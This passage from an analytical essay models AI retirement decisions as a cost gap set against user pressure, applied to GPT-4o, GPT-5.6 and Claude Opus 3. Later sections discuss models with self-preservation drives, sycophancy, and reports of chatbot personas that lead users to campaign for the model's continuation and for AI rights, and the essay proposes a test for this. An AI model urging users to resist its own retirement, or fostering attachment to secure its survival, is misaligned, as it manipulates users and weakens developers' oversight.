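If G is zero or less, the model stays available whether or not users campaign. If G is above zero but no higher than P, the model stays only if users campaign, so pressure is decisive. If G is higher than P, the model is retired even if users campaign.

The table applies the rule to three models, each with a P of 3, before and after C halves.

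| Model | C | O | H | R | G before | G after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Pressure was decisive, but now the model stays anyway |
| Large | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | The model would have gone regardless, but now pressure is decisive |
| Risky | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 19 | The model goes regardless, as before |

The risky model would go even if it cost nothing to serve, because G would still be 18.

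The overall effect depends on how many models are near each boundary. Suppose two developers each have ten old models, and P is 3 for every model. The first developer's gaps are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 and 12, and the second's are 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 10 and 12. Cheaper serving then lowers every gap by 2.

| | Stays anyway | Pressure is decisive | Goes regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, before | 0 | 5 | 5 |
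| First developer, after | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Second developer, before | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Second developer, after | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When costs fall, user pressure becomes decisive for fewer of the first developer's models and more of the second's. If users campaigned for every model, both developers would keep six, more than before. Lower costs can therefore keep more models available while making campaigns matter less.

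Outsiders can't tell which developer OpenAI or Anthropic resembles, because neither company publishes these costs. The earlier estimates suggest that a rarely used model is cheap to host, so the gap may be small for many old models. Cheaper serving would then mostly make campaigns unnecessary. But a GPU shortage or a serious legal risk could make the gap for the same models too large for campaigns to close.

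Halving C is also a generous assumption. In the earlier example with pooled hardware, halving GPU prices lowered total cost by only 7%. A saving of that size would reduce the small model's C from 4 to about 3.7, and users would still have to campaign. The opportunity cost, O, can also rise as serving gets cheaper. If C fell from 4 to 2 but O rose from 1 to 3, the gap would stay at 2.

If C fell by 30% a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume for hardware, a campaign could save the large model after about 16 months. Without a campaign, the model would be worth keeping after almost four years. Few models last that long. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), a newsletter article, cites an estimate that a model's working life has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12. Most of the cost saving would therefore come after the model's retirement, when the developer would also have to pay to restore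 it.

### When cost no longer explains a refusal

User pressure may rise as serving costs fall. A developer can say that it can't afford to keep an expensive model, and many users may accept this. If a small surcharge would clearly cover the cost, refusing to keep the model looks like the developer's choice.

Research on other kinds of software gives this idea some support. Lai reviews studies in which people resisted changes a company openly forced on them but adapted better when they could opt in. Those studies don't test whether users get angrier when keeping the old version would have been cheap.

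In the dispute over GPT-5.6, some users responded to the cost argument by offering to accept limits or pay extra. Others said they might cancel, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*. A developer that turns down an offer to cover the full cost needs a reason other than cost. If that reason is a risk of harm, the developer may not want to say so while families are suing it, and users may then assume it has no good reason.

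Wu and Lai both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Cheap, capable rivals make exit easier for users who only want good answers. But users attached to one particular model can't get it from a rival if its developer controls the weights. Wu adds that people may hesitate to leave a service that holds a lot of their data. Attached users may therefore complain loudly but keep paying, so their pressure would come mainly through publicity.

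### Softer retirement lowers the pressure

A developer can also reduce P without keeping the model. Anthropic stores the weights and gives about two months' notice. Its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* acknowledges that some users value a model's "unique character" on a personal level and recommends ways to make the change easier.

These measures help users, but they also make users easier to refuse. If softer retirement lowered P from 3 to 1.5, the developer would retire the large model even after C halved, because its gap of 2 would still exceed P. The developer would have cancelled the influence that cheaper serving gave users, at very little cost.

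Longer notice could weaken or strengthen user pressure, since it gives users time to move and campaigners time to organise. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o with no real warning and reversed the decision within days. The second time, it gave fifteen days' notice and didn't reverse the decision. This fits the idea that surprise increases pressure, but too much else changed between the two removals to be sure.

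Helping people take a model's personality elsewhere could also lower P. Lai describes research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for it as they would after a death. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that some users write files describing a chatbot's persona to move it from GPT-4o to Claude. A developer could make this easier by letting users export their memories and settings, though some users would take those files to a competitor.

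### Does giving in encourage more campaigns?

A developer that gives in pays to keep one model and may face more campaigns later. In the rule's units, keeping the large model after C halves costs 2 and refusing costs 3, so giving in saves 1. But if giving in encouraged users to fight the next four retirements, and each fight cost an extra 0.5, the developer would lose 2 later and be 1 worse off overall. It might therefore refuse even though P is higher than G.

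Cheaper serving weakens this argument, because the developer could also afford to give in next time. A cheap concession might even calm the users who are campaigning by giving them most of what they want.

OpenAI's experience doesn't clearly support either theory. After it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned again in February. OpenAI refused that time, but users still campaigned for GPT-5.6 in November. Those campaigns concerned different models and probably involved different people, so they can't show how either decision affected the next campaign.

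Some opponents of retirement argue that a developer can't end the pressure by standing firm, because a model's supporters will ask for something else. GPT-4o's supporters did move on to asking for its weights, but OpenAI hadn't granted that either by October, so standing firm seems to have done OpenAI little harm.

A developer can limit the precedent by deciding in advance which models it will keep. Some opponents suggest retiring a model only when its traffic falls below a sustainable level. People would then save a model by using it, and petitions would make no difference. This rule would be fairer than responding to the loudest campaign, though the developer's default settings and paywall would still affect the traffic.

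OpenAI's policy of generally retiring models two generations back is also predictable, but it doesn't account for traffic or complaints. Anthropic's one-off exception for Claude Opus 3 gives the next campaign to keep a model some hope, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to making another exception.

### Many cheap exceptions add up

The rule applies to one model at a time, so it can justify keeping every model without accounting for the total cost. *Nothing Lasts Forever* counts seven Opus models released in about fifteen months, a rate of 5.6 a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have 28 more after five years. If each model costs $34,000 a year for pooled hardware and $200,000 a year for upkeep, keeping all 28 would cost about $6.6 million a year.

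That is a small amount for a large developer, but the upkeep estimate assumes half an engineer's time per model, or 14 engineers in total. Each model might also have fewer users, since people would be divided among more models.

The developer could respond by capping the number of old models it serves, for example at five. If users wanted a sixth, the developer would have to drop one of the others to add it, so supporters of different models would compete with each other. User pressure could then decide which model gets the last place however cheap serving became, unless the developer added a place for every model users wanted. Lower costs would let the developer afford more places, but limited staff time could still keep the list short.

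### Applying the rule to the recorded cases

Outsiders can usually see only whether a model stayed, and several explanations often fit the same result.

| Case | What the rule implies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers in August 2025 | G was above zero and no higher than P | How large either was |
| OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026 | G was higher than P | Whether G had risen or P had fallen |
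| Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 for paying users | G was no higher than P | Whether pressure made any difference |
| OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol's removal from ChatGPT | G seems to be higher than P so far | Whether OpenAI will change its mind |

The only case in which user pressure was almost certainly decisive was OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025. Even then, OpenAI restored it only for paying users, which made it cheaper to offer than when it was the default for everyone. Limiting access can therefore help a user campaign succeed even if GPU prices don't change.

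At least four explanations fit the opposite result in February. Fewer people were using GPT-4o, so keeping it protected less revenue. The lawsuits had raised the expected harm. OpenAI had made its newer models warmer, which may have reduced the pressure from users. Giving in a second time would have set a stronger precedent. A rise in hardware costs seems a less likely explanation, because GPU rents fell in the first quarter of 2026, although OpenAI may not pay market rents.

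For Claude Opus 3, R has to include benefits that aren't revenue, such as the model's value to researchers and what Anthropic hoped to learn from the experiment.

The GPT-5.6 case also depends on how long the pressure lasts. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reports that fans of the model consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. According to Infobae, OpenAI expects people to come round to the new model, and if they do, the company only needs to wait for the pressure to fade.

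Most retirements do not provoke a campaign this large. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, relays the company's announcement that it would shut down seven specialised API models on 23 July 2026. OpenAI said this was "to improve reliability and simplify model selection", and both reasons belong under H. When P is close to zero, even a small inconvenience justifies retiring a model.

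Retiring a model might sometimes increase revenue. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 mini in its API on 11 December 2026 and suggests GPT-6.1 Terra as a substitute. According to prices that TecAdmin lists, Terra costs $2.00 per million tokens on the three-to-one blend, compared with about $0.69 for GPT-5 mini. If customers switched to Terra and used the same number of tokens, R would be negative, and OpenAI could have a reason to retire GPT-5 mini even if serving it cost nothing. But customers can also choose GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.20 on the same blend, so this doesn't show that OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 mini to raise prices.

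An offer from users to pay the full cost, both C and O, would help separate these explanations. If the developer still refused, its reason would have to be harm, complexity, precedent or some other commercial interest.

### Does legacy access reward models that people get attached to?

If campaigns decide which models stay available, those models may be the ones people find hardest to give up. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions to the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, argues that attachment makes a model harder to discontinue. Companies may then keep old models longer than their technical quality would justify, including models with known safety problems. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional responsiveness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The researcher considered the attachment itself a safety concern.

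Cheaper serving doesn't always make this problem worse. Suppose two models have the large model's costs and revenue, but people love one (P is 3) and merely find the other useful (P is 0.5). At first both have a gap of 6, and the developer retires both. When C halves, the gap falls to 2 and the developer keeps only the loved model. When C halves again, the gap falls to zero and the developer keeps both. Attachment matters most at intermediate costs, when a developer can afford to keep some old models but not all of them.

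Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available partly because it was "beloved by many users", so users' affection can influence which models a company keeps. But people can become attached to a model because it is honest or because it flatters them, and a company can't tell which from a petition. Keeping models that people love for their honesty could be good for safety.

It matters more whether a surviving model affects later ones. Unlike an animal that survives to pass on its genes, an old model does not produce successors by staying available. If developers train and choose its successors on other grounds, an optional legacy tier should have little effect on them.

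OpenAI's record partly supports this view. Wu notes that the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers while trying to reduce one of the older model's riskiest qualities in the new default model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the same safety tests across model generations. Its examples for GPT-6.2 include getting around restrictions and misleading users but not emotional dependence, though the list covers only some of the tests.

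Old models can still influence new ones, though. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a developer trained its next model on ratings from a legacy model's fans, their preferences would shape it directly. This seems a much stronger influence than a few decisions a year about which old models to keep, but a developer can prevent it by leaving those ratings out of training.

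Popular models also bring in money long before anyone proposes to retire them. Wu cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached a record $20.3 million that month. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from the model's manner. But a developer that wanted to profit from attachment would have a good reason to design new models to encourage it, whether or not it kept the old ones.

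Retiring a model can also spread its qualities to its successors. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer partly to satisfy people who preferred GPT-4o, which changed the models for many other users. A permanent legacy option might have let OpenAI serve the people who preferred GPT-4o without changing the default. But OpenAI made these changes while subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, so a permanent option might not have been enough.

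Some opponents of retirement believe that frequent retirements are the greater danger. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argue that developers shouldn't take even partly irreversible steps while it is so uncertain whether they can control models with drives towards self-preservation. A further argument in this debate is that if a model will soon disappear however well it behaves, training may favour quick exploitation over lasting cooperation.

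One critic predicted that Anthropic would drop Claude Opus 4 without the special terms it gave Opus 3, and warned that later models would learn that only admired models get such treatment. Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026, apparently without those terms.

The complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, but the predicted effect on later models is speculative. News of the retirement would have to reach their training data and then change how they behave. The shutdown tests that Anthropic cites as a reason to preserve weights show only that a model can respond to a threat described in its context, which is much easier than learning from a predecessor's retirement.

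A developer could reduce both dangers by choosing which old models to keep on grounds other than users' affection, such as traffic or research value. It could also keep every model that passes its safety tests, if serving became cheap enough.

### Do chatbots encourage users to campaign for them?

The closest evidence comes from Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an informal investigation of hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found repeated cases in which a chatbot adopted a mystical persona and its user began posting manifestos, sharing prompts that produced similar personas, or arguing for AI rights. The vast majority of these cases began with GPT-4o. CivAI reports that about 30% of cases led to some kind of project.

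Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return in August 2025 and that "future models will know it works". But inspiring a campaign is different from asking for one, and Lopez doesn't show GPT-4o telling users to demand its return. OpenAI had also removed the model from most people's ChatGPT in the days when that campaign succeeded, though earlier conversations could still have influenced those users. Later models may also learn from text about the campaign's failure in February.

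The investigation can't show how common this behaviour is, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group. One reader objected that the comparison with parasites is misleading because the users may sincerely believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make their advocacy misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that many acted from altruism or curiosity but thought chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Either motive could lead someone to sign a petition.

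*Persona Parasitology* argues that a chatbot doesn't need to intend any of this, because the thing that spreads is a pattern of text, and patterns that lead people to repeat them will become more common. A persona can sound kind and sincere and still belong to a pattern that spreads by using people's time and attention. The essay predicts that personas that ask for continuity and AI rights will do well for this reason.

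The essay also points out that developers control training and often replace models within months, which may wipe out some of these patterns. Legacy access would remove that interruption. However, the essay predicts that patterns that depend on a long private relationship will do less harm than those that spread through public posts, because the private ones last only while the user is well enough to keep talking. If so, a legacy model open only to its existing users would be less worrying than one open to new users.

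Lopez thinks OpenAI's 27 March 2025 update to GPT-4o was the main cause of these personas, because cases increased sharply at the start of April. The coalition that wants OpenAI to publish GPT-4o is asking for the March 2025 version, which may be the one that most readily produced these personas if Lopez is right. But the timing is weak evidence, since OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's memory on 10 April and may have tested the feature on some users earlier.

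A developer could test the main claim by telling several models that they are about to be retired, having each one talk to the same set of simulated users, and counting how often it urges them to protest. Some of the users should be attached to the model and others indifferent, to show whether the model puts more pressure on people who are already dependent. If an old model urged users to protest no more often than its replacement did, the fear that it would recruit users to defend it would be a poor reason to retire it.
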